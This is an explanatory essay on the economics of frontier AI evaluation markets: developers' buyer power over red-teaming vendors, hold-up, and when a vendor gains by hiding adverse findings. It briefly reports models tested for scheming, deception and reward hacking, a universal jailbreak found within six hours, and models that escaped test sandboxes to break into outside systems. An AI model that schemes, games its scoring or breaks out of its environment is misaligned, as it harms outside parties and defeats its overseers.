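# Buyer power of a few frontier AI developers over the companies that evaluate and red-team their models

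## Who buys frontier AI evaluations, who sells them and how a test is commissioned

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They often let outsiders test a model before its release and, lately, during training. The outsiders check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards hold up against a determined attacker. An organisation that does this work is an evaluator, whether or not it is paid, and an evaluator that sells the work is a vendor. Many vendors specialise in red-teaming, which means attacking a model or its safeguards to find weak points.

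Anybody can test a model that is already on sale. In a commissioned evaluation, the evaluator arranges the test with the developer, works under the developer's agreement and usually gets access that the public does not have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these deals as one-off, confidential contracts in which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A few customers therefore have considerable control over the organisations that check them. That control may affect what evaluators charge, what they study and, most importantly, how willing they are to report bad news.

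### A market with few buyers

The client list of one London-based evaluator, Apollo Research, suggests how few buyers there are. Apollo looks for models that scheme against their developers. Its *18 Month Update* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as partners, with work for Amazon and Microsoft just beginning.

Other developers buy fewer outside evaluations or disclose less about them. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent in using outside testers. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed developers in 2025, xAI said it had commissioned no outside test of the model it was asked about before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it intended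 to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them.

Economists call a market with only a few buyers an oligopsony. The worry about such markets is buyer power, a customer's ability to get better terms because the seller has few other customers. Better terms usually means a lower price, but in this market it could also mean a narrower test, a shorter deadline or the final say over what is published.

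Sellers are scarce too, so having few buyers does not guarantee buyer power. Brundage and colleagues put dedicated safety-evaluation capacity at "only a few hundred full-time employees", most of them in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Their figures for individual organisations are rough: 21 to 50 staff at METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, 15 to 20 at Apollo, and more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI, which has £66 million a year. The estimate dates from January 2026, relies on public information and probably leaves out most commercial security firms, but its order of magnitude is hard to dispute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include buyers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, acknowledges that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that the field still lacks a sustainable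 way of paying for it.

A developer that wants a respected evaluator to test its model therefore also has limited choice. Which side needs the other more varies by evaluator and depends in large part on where the evaluator gets its money.

### Evaluators by source of money

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, as direct payment or as credit for using its models, and that some decline. It also says that no payment depends on the results. By this account, anyone who evaluates OpenAI's models unpaid has chosen to. An organisation's legal form does not show whether it is paid, since nonprofits can also charge fees.

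METR has historically turned down payment from developers for its evaluations but accepted free model access and computing credits. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, made a similar arrangement when it agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining the company's own alignment tests. Neither the lab nor its staff accept payment for the pilot, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI does cover the computing costs and supply devices and desks, and an evaluator could not easily replace some of this support.

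Philanthropists pay much of the salary bill instead, which has drawn its own criticism. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for the trade, and found many of them tied together by effective-altruist money and by people who move between them. One METR board member, for instance, had earlier been a founding adviser to Transluce. The paper also described people who had worked in turn at OpenAI, a grant-maker and an evaluator. This is a fair complaint about independence in general, but it concerns dependence on donors rather than on the companies under test. An evaluator that lives on grants does not lose its income because OpenAI disliked a report.

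Apollo has moved the other way, from donations towards fees. At the end of 2024 it was still seeking recurring seven-figure commitments from donors, and its leaders spent much of their time fundraising. A year later, in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asked the parties it works for to pay fair market value, arguing that a healthy evaluation industry should pay its evaluators as more established industries do. The same policy rules out fees that depend on the outcome, and separate grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer away from that developer's evaluation. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with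 a public purpose written into its charter. It gave fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations as a reason.

Several other vendors were founded as commercial firms. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests what models can do in cyberattacks. Gray Swan and Haize Labs test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks, the prompts and tricks that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. Goodfire sells interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes. Goodfire, Apollo, METR and Transluce were the four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in November 2026. In an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems.

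Goodfire looks odd in that group. OpenAI said the main audience for Goodfire's findings was OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarked that the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He has a point, and it applies to other firms too. The Frontier Model Forum lists three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, testing its safety claims by independent methods, and supplementing its staff with expertise it lacks. A developer that hires a biologist or a hacker to supplement its team wants to learn about serious problems privately and early, so that it can fix them. Its interests are more mixed when the work is meant to reassure outsiders. The same vendor may sell both services to the same customer, but buyer power is a much bigger worry when the work is for reassurance.

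The remaining evaluators are government institutes, chiefly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund them, so a developer cannot threaten their budgets by taking its business elsewhere, but it can still decide what they have access to. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes UK AISI's work on one OpenAI model. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all the safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration to verify that.

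### One test from start to finish

The pre-release testing of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI launched in 2025, is a useful case because OpenAI answered the Future of Life Institute's questions about it in some detail.

The work starts with scoping, when the parties settle who will test what. For OpenAI's o3, METR measured how well the model could carry out tasks on its own and whether it engaged in reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task). Pattern Labs covered cyberattacks, and Apollo covered scheming and strategic deception. The American institute covered cyber and biological risks, and the British one covered those as well as chemical risks, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended, with the outside teams using their own methods, but the developer still chooses whom to invite and for which risk.

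Next come the legal papers. Assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement so that OpenAI can show them confidential material, and the same contracts govern publication.

The evaluator then gets access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the one customers receive. The o3 testers had early checkpoints and later the launch candidates, and at least one tester had a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests. The longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks. Testers could send more queries than ordinary customers, up to a cap. This access was fairly generous for the time. Brundage and colleagues report that test windows rarely exceed a few weeks and often shrink to days. Apollo Research recalled in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders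 often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

Testing a model requires judgement. A year after o3, METR (2026) ran its standard suite of software tasks on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's risks. METR cautioned that its measurement depended heavily on its own analytical choices. When a result leaves this much to interpretation, two honest evaluators could report it quite differently, and an evaluator could soften a conclusion without reporting any false numbers.

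The draft then goes to the developer. OpenAI says it reviews and approves assessors' publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report opens with a note on independence, which discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text. Checking a draft for trade secrets is reasonable, and a developer can catch evaluators' factual mistakes. But the review would also let a developer ask for gentler wording, and readers of the final text cannot tell which kind of change it made.

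Most readers see the results in the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. For o3, OpenAI either agreed on excerpts with the evaluator or wrote its own summary and showed it to the evaluator before release, but OpenAI had the final say over what went into the card. The evaluator may also publish a separate, longer report, which needs OpenAI's approval if it draws on the pre-release work. The evaluator can rerun its tests on the public version and publish the results without approval, but by then OpenAI has already decided to release the model and the helpful-only version is unavailable.

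### What a vendor stands to lose

An adverse finding is a result that a developer has reason to want unpublished, such as the jailbreak that UK AISI found in six hours. Brundage and colleagues argue that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid or soften such findings, because their access to future models depends on good relations with developers. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the paper's many authors, so the argument comes partly from people who know this pressure at first hand and who also have an interest in rules that would protect evaluators from it.

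Evaluators also face financial pressure under an issuer-pays arrangement, in which the party being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. The name comes from credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it. OpenAI and Apollo have promised that no fee depends on the result, which addresses the most direct form of the problem. But the promises don't guarantee that a developer will hire the evaluator again after an unfavorable result.

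How much an assessor needs the next job from a client depends on client importance, the share of the assessor's revenue that comes from that client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once that share reaches 10 or 15 per cent. If a vendor earned all its revenue in equal fees from the six organisations on Apollo's 2024 list, each would account for about 17 per cent, above both thresholds. It would need at least eleven equal-paying clients to keep each below 10 per cent, and fewer frontier developers than that regularly buy this kind of work. Grants or customers other than frontier developers would lower the shares, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold.

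Vendors also have a reason to report adverse findings. A developer gains little from an outside test unless outsiders believe it, so a vendor's reputation for candour is a large part of what it sells. A vendor caught hiding an adverse finding may lose its standing with every customer at once, along with the staff who joined because they cared about the work. Whether that risk outweighs the risk of losing the client probably depends on how likely the concealment is to be discovered and how much of the vendor's income comes from that client.

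No one has measured this directly. A researcher would want to compare the fee, first draft and published text of many evaluations, ideally with paid and unpaid evaluators testing the same model. Fees and contracts are mostly secret, and almost all drafts are too. Even a full set of drafts would not show the tests that a vendor never proposed because it guessed the customer would not like them.

The available evidence on the question is indirect. Economic theory predicts the direction of the pressure but not its strength. Tax filings and company accounts show what some evaluators earn, but seldom who pays them. There are decades of data on financial auditors whose clients must disclose the fees they pay, but auditing is a different profession, subject to regulators and lawsuits. Published contract terms show what a developer may do, and accounts of particular tests show what one did in that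 case. Evaluators' reports contain the adverse findings that were published, not any that were withheld, and lists of who tested which model show changes of evaluator but not the reasons for them. New laws that require outside audits may eventually allow a comparison of conditions before and after they took effect.

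## What economic theory predicts when few buyers face specialised sellers

The textbook account of oligopsony suits a market in which a few meatpackers buy cattle from many ranchers. Each packer knows that buying more cattle will raise the price it pays for all of them, so it buys fewer. The packers therefore buy fewer cattle, at a lower price, than they would in a competitive market, and the ranchers with the highest costs go out of business. The account assumes that sellers are numerous and interchangeable and all face roughly the same price.

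Bilateral bargaining theory fits custom evaluations of frontier models better than the cattle-market model, in which a few buyers face many interchangeable sellers. A developer that wants an outside test for scheming can ask only a handful of organisations, each would run a different test, and the two sides negotiate every contract separately. The theory gives a range of possible prices, from the vendor's costs up to what the test is worth to the developer. Where the two sides settle depends largely on how well each would do without a deal. The number of buyers still matters, mainly because a vendor with other customers needs any one deal less. The cattle-market model might work better for routine red-teaming, if a developer can hire many people by the hour to write hostile prompts and easily replace any of them.

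### Hold-up

A vendor's bargaining position gets worse once it has spent money to serve one customer. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day and paying off the machine takes $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. The press would be worth only $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere. The owner's quasi-rent, the money it would lose if this publisher left, is $5,500 minus $1,500 minus $1,000, or $3,000 a day.

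Now suppose a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500. The first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its offer to just above $3,500, and the owner will still do best by accepting. That puts $2,000 of the quasi-rent at risk, compared with all $3,000 if there were no second publisher. This is called hold-up. It doesn't require a concentrated market, because the investment ties two firms together even if many firms competed on both sides before the deal.

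An evaluator could become dependent on one developer by building a secure facility to that developer's specification, or by writing test software that works only with the developer's internal tools. A library of tasks that runs on any developer's model does not create this dependence. Hold-up is therefore a serious risk only for evaluators that spend heavily on things no other customer wants.

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) summarises the economist Oliver Williamson's 1979 argument that trouble arises when the parties will have a lot of value to divide later and cannot write a contract that clearly divides it. Such a contract is hard to write for evaluations, because the task can change after it starts. The evaluator may find strange behaviour that needs another week of work, or the developer may retrain the model halfway through.

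Grossman and Hart argued that when a contract doesn't cover a decision about an asset, the asset's owner makes it. If a publisher wants an extra print run that the contract doesn't mention, whoever owns the press decides. In an evaluation, the developer owns the model, so it decides whether the evaluator gets an extra week with it. The evaluator owns its tests and its reputation, and can refuse to let the developer use either.

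In Grossman and Hart's formal model, the parties always reach an efficient deal in the end, because renegotiation costs nothing and they split the gains evenly. But the managers usually invest the wrong amount beforehand, because each gives half the weight to how the investment would pay off if the talks collapsed, which never happens in the model. Klein and colleagues expected firms to avoid specialised investments for fear of being locked in. That would lead evaluators to develop more generic tests and fewer tailored closely to one developer's systems.

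The classic remedy for hold-up is for one firm to buy the other. Klein and colleagues give the example of General Motors, which in 1919 promised to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 per cent. The promise protected Fisher's investment in stamping machines, but it also left General Motors with little freedom to buy elsewhere. Demand then rose sharply, General Motors decided it was paying too much, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Economists have since disputed parts of this history, but the reasoning still applies. A developer could end hold-up in the same way, by buying its evaluator or doing the tests itself. The results would then no longer be outside evidence, so for tests meant to reassure the public, the parties have to rely on contracts.

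### A price before and after the money is spent

Suppose a custom test is worth $600,000 to a developer and costs a vendor $400,000, of which $300,000 goes on preparation that has no other use and $100,000 on running the test. If the two sides split the gains evenly, the price is halfway between the most the developer would pay and the least the vendor would accept.

Before the vendor has spent anything, the least it would accept is $400,000. The price is $500,000 and each side gains $100,000.

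Suppose the developer reopens the deal after the vendor has spent $300,000 on preparation. The vendor can't recover that money, and finishing the work will cost another $100,000, so it is better off accepting any price above $100,000 than walking away. Halfway between $100,000 and $600,000 is $350,000. At that price the vendor loses $50,000, because it will have spent $400,000 in total. The test is as valuable as before, but $150,000 has moved from the vendor to the developer.

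A second buyer that would pay $500,000 for the same work protects the vendor. The vendor would then accept no less than $500,000, so the price is $550,000 and the vendor makes a profit of $150,000. If that buyer had been there from the start, the price before the preparation would also have been $550,000, so the spending no longer weakens the vendor's bargaining position. In the printing-press example, the rival's bid only sets a minimum price. On that assumption, the price here would be just above $500,000, which still leaves the vendor a profit.

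A rival developer has little use for a test of another company's unreleased model. Its presence as a second potential buyer therefore protects a vendor only if the vendor can use the software it has already prepared to test the rival's model at little extra cost. The vendor's protection depends on how much of its preparation it can reuse, as well as on how many developers there are.

A vendor that expects the $50,000 loss will turn the job down or ask for the preparation money first. Prepayment moves the risk to the developer. If the developer pays the $300,000 up front and nobody else can do the test, the vendor can reopen the deal and get another $350,000 by the same even split. The developer would then have paid $650,000 for a test worth $600,000. Klein and colleagues also saw this danger, noting that their press owner could allege breakdowns or threaten to remove the machine. Paying in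 stages as the work proceeds would reduce the risk for both sides.

A vendor that would accept a $150,000 cut to its $500,000 fee might instead keep the full fee and concede on access, scope or wording, if the contract leaves these vague. A developer in a hurry to launch may care much more about the wording than about the money.

### When hiding bad news pays

Linda DeAngelo connected this kind of bargaining to auditors' honesty in two 1981 papers. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains and criticises them. DeAngelo assumed that an auditor's costs fall as it learns a client's business. Firms competing for a new client therefore bid below their first-year costs and recover the loss later, when the incumbent can charge more than its costs. The auditor loses these later profits, called quasi-rents, if the client leaves, which gives the client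 leverage.

An auditor that bends a report for one client risks losing its other clients if anyone finds out. DeAngelo treated the profits from those other clients as a bond that the auditor forfeits if caught. Large firms have the most to lose, so they should be the most independent. Simunic and Stein called the argument mechanistic and pointed out that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. Their objection weakens the argument only slightly for AI evaluation vendors, because they can have profits to lose for other reasons, such as software that only one client needs.

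The trade-off fits in one line of algebra. Suppose a vendor has made an adverse finding about a developer's model. Let s be that developer's share of the vendor's future profits, q the chance that it leaves if the vendor reports the bad news, and d the chance that hidden bad news comes out and drives the other clients away. If total future profits are 1, reporting costs the vendor qs on average and hiding costs it d(1 − s). Hiding pays when

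qs > d(1 − s), which is the same as s > d/(q + d).

With illustrative values of q = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent. If the developer accounts for half the vendor's profits, reporting costs the vendor 15 per cent of its future profits on average, and hiding costs it 10 per cent. If the vendor has six equal clients, reporting costs it about 5 per cent and hiding about 17 per cent.

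The formula leaves out a good deal. The vendor cares only about average profit and has no conscience. Silence keeps the favoured client for certain, even after exposure, while every other client leaves. Honest reporting neither wins nor loses business elsewhere, and nobody sues. Changing these assumptions or the two probabilities moves the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Hiding pays if the client's share of profits exceeds |
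|---|---|
| None (q = 0.3, d = 0.2) | 40% |
| Secrecy cuts the chance of exposure to 0.05 | 14% |
| The client is less likely to leave (q = 0.1) | 67% |
| Exposure drives away only half the other business | 25% |
| Exposure costs the vendor the favoured client too | 67% |
| Exposure brings damages equal to half of all future profits | 60% |
| Exposure brings those damages and costs the favoured client | Hiding never pays |

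Secrecy strongly affects whether a vendor gains from hiding bad news. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, even a vendor with six equal clients would profit from hiding it. Confidential contracts and unpublished drafts presumably lower that chance, although outsiders can find some of the same problems once the model is on sale.

The vendor's other clients may also be more forgiving than DeAngelo's argument requires, because they are developers too. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, modelled credit-rating agencies that want a public reputation with investors for credibility and a private one with securities issuers for leniency. Where issuers are few, the agencies may inflate ratings to build the private reputation. An AI vendor in that position might lose little of its other business if its leniency were exposed, and might even win some by being discreet.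 In *Rating the raters*, another model of rating agencies, reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products, a condition close to the threshold here.

But the favoured client may well leave after a scandal, since a discredited evaluator can no longer reassure anybody. Hiding then pays only if qs > d, or s > d/q. If exposure is at least as likely as losing the client over honest reporting, hiding never pays, however dominant the client is.

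Liability works in the same direction. If exposure also brings damages worth L times total future profits, the original threshold rises to d(1 + L)/(q + d). Damages can be large in financial auditing. *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (Antle, Griffin and colleagues, 1997), which the accountants' trade body commissioned, reported that the six biggest American accounting firms incurred $1.08 billion in judgments, settlements and legal defence in 1993, about 19 per cent of their accounting and auditing revenue before insurance. However, in the model of *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards* (2016), an auditor that faces damages as well as reputation losses may choose to fall short of the legal standard and do worse work than if only its reputation were at stake.

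DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both finds a problem and reports it. The formula covers only the reporting. A vendor that wants to please a client can also search less thoroughly, by choosing an easier test or stopping early. This may be more tempting than hiding a result, because there is no finding to leak and exposure is therefore much less likely.

### Why scarce evaluators have power too

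In practice, the developer may have much less bargaining power than the discussion so far suggests, because qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer that falls out with its evaluator may not find another in time.

Time is especially valuable before a launch. Klein and colleagues noted that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally don't. A newspaper that loses its printer for a day loses that day's paper, but a book can be printed later. A frontier model launch looks more like the newspaper case, because an evaluator that stops work two weeks before release can force the developer to delay or to launch without the test.

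The evaluator's name also gives it leverage. Antle and colleagues observed that honest clients want independent auditors. Simunic and Stein described how companies often replace a satisfactory local accountant with a well-known national firm when they first sell shares to the public. The companies pay for the firm's name because investors can't inspect the audit itself. An evaluator under pressure to soften its report can threaten to withdraw its name, but the threat is much weaker when the developer wants only private advice.

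Scarcity also reduces what a vendor loses when a client leaves. If the vendor has a waiting list, it loses only the difference in profit between that client's work and the next job in the queue. A client might supply half of a busy vendor's revenue and still have little power over it. The s in the formula should therefore measure profits that the vendor could not replace. Antle and colleagues used revenue because they had no data on quasi-rents, and anyone studying AI evaluators will probably have to do the same. Theorists also disagree about who ends up with these profits. Gigler and Penno (1995), in *Imperfect Competition in Audit Markets*, showed that when an incumbent auditor's profits come from lower costs than its rivals', switching costs may reduce those profits to the client's benefit.

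Losing a large client is costly, but going easy on one to keep its business can also be risky. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, reasoned that a bad audit of a prominent company does more harm to the auditor's reputation and invites bigger lawsuits. In the formula, d may rise with s. That seems plausible for AI, since independent researchers are likely to examine the best-known models most closely, and some will find what the evaluator left out.

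Repeated dealing restrains both sides. In the price example, the developer gains $150,000 by reopening the deal, but it makes $100,000 on every test at the agreed price. If the vendor refuses to work for it again and nobody else can offer the same test, missing two future tests would lose the developer more than it gained, ignoring the discount for waiting. Evaluators also talk to each other, so the next one may ask for payment up front. Klein and colleagues cited evidence that businesses rarely use legal sanctions and rely mostly on this fear of losing future trade. The restraint weakens if either side expects the relationship to end soon, for instance because the developer is building its own testing team.

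Repeated dealing protects the public less than it protects the developer and vendor, because the public is not a party to the bargain. A vendor that softens its report at the developer's request hasn't cheated its customer. A vendor that reports bad news would lose the steady profits that lead both sides to deal fairly on price, so a vendor whose fees the developer has pushed down to break-even has less reason to flatter it. High fees are therefore good evidence that a vendor has bargaining strength, but they are poor evidence of its candour unless it could earn about as much elsewhere.

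| | If developers have the upper hand | If evaluators are scarce and need to be credible | If repeated dealing restrains both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Low; developers reopen deals after vendors have spent money, so vendors ask for prepayment | Well above cost; vendors turn work away | Steady and high enough to make the relationship worth keeping |
| Scope | Developers narrow it late; vendors prefer generic tests they can reuse | Vendors choose the questions and refuse inadequate access | The parties settle changes informally; vendors risk more custom work |
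| Reporting | Vendors soften, omit or avoid finding bad news, most of all when one client dominates | Vendors publish bad news under their own names and walk away if pressed | Vendors keep their promises to developers, but may still soften bad news to protect future work |

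## What public records reveal about vendors' dependence on a few customers

The larger the share of a vendor's future profits that comes from one developer, the more the vendor has to fear from losing that developer. Vendors rarely publish this share, and many don't publish their revenue either. Outsiders have to estimate the share from system cards, interviews, grant records and company filings, which vary widely in quality.

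### Counting evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to trace who runs and funds these evaluations. It covers 75 public system cards for frontier models and matches each of the 519 evaluations in them to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the evaluations in-house, which leaves about 166 run by others, or slightly more than two per card.

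The same outside evaluators appeared in different developers' model cards, and some had funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The overlap is mildly reassuring, since an evaluator that works for three developers can lose one and stay in business.

The study also found that the same few philanthropic, corporate and government funders recurred, and that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Suppose, for example, that ten evaluators each have one main funder, drawn at random from a pool of five. The probability that at least one funder backs six or more evaluators is about 3 per cent, so chance would be an unlikely explanation if one did.

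But ruling out luck is a weak test. Some funders have far more money than others, so almost any industry would look concentrated by this standard. The finding also covers funders of every kind, including foundations, whose money no developer can cut off. And the map includes only disclosed funding. Foundations tend to announce their grants, while companies tend to keep their contracts confidential, so developers probably supply a larger share of the money than the map shows.

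A developer's share of a vendor's evaluations can also differ greatly from its share of the vendor's revenue. Suppose a vendor runs nine quick tests for one developer at $20,000 each and one long project for another at $820,000. The first developer accounts for 90 per cent of the evaluations but only 18 per cent of the revenue. Someone counting evaluations in system cards would conclude that the vendor depends mainly on the first developer, although the second provides 82 per cent of its revenue.

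### How much each kind of record proves

For individual vendors, the available records range from a logo on a website to audited accounts.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Credit in a system card | The evaluator tested that model | Whether anyone paid, and how much |
| Customer logo or client list | Some working relationship | Payment, dates and any customers the vendor left out |
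| Investor's announcement | What the vendor told its investor, at best | Everything above; the investor also gains from a flattering account |
| Founder's interview | Who pays, if the founder says so directly; sometimes rough contract sizes | Exact shares; no accountant has checked the claims |
| Funding page | Donors, and often the amounts | Small gifts and, usually, customers' fees |
| Government contract notice | The supplier and often a maximum value | What the government paid in a given year |
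| US nonprofit tax filing | Total revenue, with donations separate from fees | Customers' names, most donors' names and the value of free services |
| UK company accounts | Assets and debts; revenue too, for larger companies | Usually the customers; small companies may leave out revenue |
| Financial documents for investors | Customers' shares of revenue | Little, but they rarely become public |

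None of the first three proves that a developer paid anything, but a researcher can use them to list possible customers and then check that list against better records.

### Irregular

Irregular has an unusually long public record of being paid by developers. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023. In CTech's *We're aiming to build the next Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike* (2026), they recalled asking AI companies which problems they couldn't solve and offering to work on them for free, which led to their work with OpenAI and Anthropic. At least some of Irregular's early work was therefore unpaid, so a credit in an old system card does not necessarily indicate a sale.

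By September 2025 the company had paying customers. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million and reached "millions in annual revenue". Sequoia Capital, which led the investment, repeated the revenue claim in its post *Partnering with Irregular*. Kovacs, writing in the trade press, was more careful, saying in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* that the company "claims" this revenue. All three accounts of the revenue probably come from Irregular.

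The founders' statements are better evidence because they link revenue to particular customers. In CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, they said they had "revenues coming from the largest labs in the world", citing OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. The article also listed the British government as a client and reported a staff of 25.

In 2026 the founders told CTech that they had signed "several seven-figure contracts" in 2025, which made the company profitable that year "almost by accident". They did not name the customers. The company had 40 staff by then and 50 by September, when Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported a new investment round that was not yet final. A year earlier investors had valued the company at $450 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*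 (2026).

Some of these statements are hard to reconcile. Nevo told Globes in September 2026 that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients", which suggests a recent change. But a year earlier the founders had listed OpenAI as a source of revenue, and Sequoia Capital had already named Google DeepMind among the companies Irregular worked with. Nevo may have been speaking loosely, or small research projects may have turned into proper contracts. The word "client" doesn't show when either company began paying Irregular or how much it paid.

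Security incidents revealed that Meta was a customer of Irregular. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had reached the real internet during Irregular's cybersecurity tests and broken into outside systems. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Meta was the third to confirm such a case. Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the problem had affected any other clients. Its 2025 announcement had highlighted OpenAI and Anthropic, so anyone relying on it would have missed at least one large customer.

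Irregular accepted part of the blame, for misconfiguring the test environment's internet connection. OpenAI and Anthropic still said they would keep working with it, and Nevo said its work for the leading developers had grown over the past year. This is limited evidence that Irregular has some bargaining power, because if it had been easy to replace, it would probably have lost at least one of these two customers. But the developers' own systems had contributed to the problem, and developers may forgive a technical mistake more readily than a report that embarrasses them.

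### Putting limits on a customer's share

Even when fees are undisclosed, the number of customers a vendor has sets a minimum for how much it depends on the largest one. A vendor with n customers must get at least 1/n of its revenue from the largest, because the customers' shares have to add up to the whole. A vendor with four customers, for example, gets at least 25 per cent of its revenue from one of them.

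This floor depends on an accurate customer count. The true floor is lower if the list omits a customer, and higher if a listed customer paid nothing that year, because fewer customers then supplied the revenue.

Irregular's publicly known customers in 2026 were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the British government. If that list were complete, the largest would supply at least 20 per cent of its revenue. To get every customer below 15 per cent, the higher of the two thresholds common in other professions, Irregular would need at least seven customers paying nearly equal amounts. The company says it works with "governments", so it could have seven customers, but such an even split would be unusual.

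The Herfindahl index summarises how a vendor's revenue is spread across all its customers by adding up the squares of their shares. For a vendor whose three customers supply 50, 30 and 20 per cent of revenue, it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. Three equal customers would give 0.33, and a single customer would give 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal customers that would produce the same index, in this case about 2.6.

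The largest customer's share must also lie between the index and its square root, which here means between 38 and 62 per cent. A vendor could therefore tell outsiders a good deal about its dependence by publishing its index, without naming a customer or disclosing a fee.

Known contracts narrow the range further. Suppose a vendor earns $6 million a year from three developers and one government, and public records show that the government paid $600,000. The developers paid the other $5.4 million, so the largest paid at least $1.8 million, or 30 per cent of the total. If each developer paid at least $1 million, the largest paid at most $3.4 million, or 57 per cent. The illustrative 40 per cent threshold for hiding bad news falls inside that range, so even this much information might not show whether the largest developer's share exceeds it. Real contract notices are less precise, because many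 give a maximum for several years and the government may spend less.

Staff numbers give a rough idea of costs. Suppose Irregular employed 20 people on average in 2025 and each cost it $250,000, including computing and rent. Its costs would have been $5 million and, since it made a profit, its revenue would have been at least that much. A customer with a seven-figure contract would have supplied at most 20 per cent of that revenue if it paid $1 million, but up to 60 per cent if it paid $3 million.

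This method of estimating revenue fails for a company that loses money, because investors may be paying the staff. On the same assumptions, $80 million would cover 50 employees for more than six years with no customers. Investors' money also makes the loss of a client easier to survive, but it doesn't fully protect the company, since investors who paid for rapid growth would be unhappy if OpenAI left.

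### Tax filings and funding pages

American charities file public tax returns that list donations separately from fees for services. Readers can use these returns to work out how much of a nonprofit evaluator's income comes from customers, but not how much comes from a particular customer such as OpenAI. Charities don't count donated services as revenue on the form, so free access to a model may not appear in the figures.

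A single year's return can be very misleading about how much a vendor depends on one customer. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports from filings that Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. If Redwood had billed a developer $20,000 in 2024, that customer would have supplied about 91 per cent of the year's revenue, but only 0.2 per cent of the two-year total. The article gets a comparison wrong elsewhere (it describes $37.8 billion as roughly seven times $336 million), so the filings themselves would be a safer source. Large swings are common among charities, however, because they often record a multi-year grant all at once.

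Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and builds tests for models, discloses much more about its funding than it has to. Its *Funders* page lists the date and amount of nearly every donation of $70,000 or more. The published donations total about $50 million since 2022. About 96 per cent of that came from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), including $22.7 million in October 2026.

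The page also names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as clients, with a year and a short description of each project, but gives no fees. Epoch says most of its funding comes from grants and donations, so its clients together supply less than half. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise its partners. Publishing the fees would let readers calculate each developer's share.

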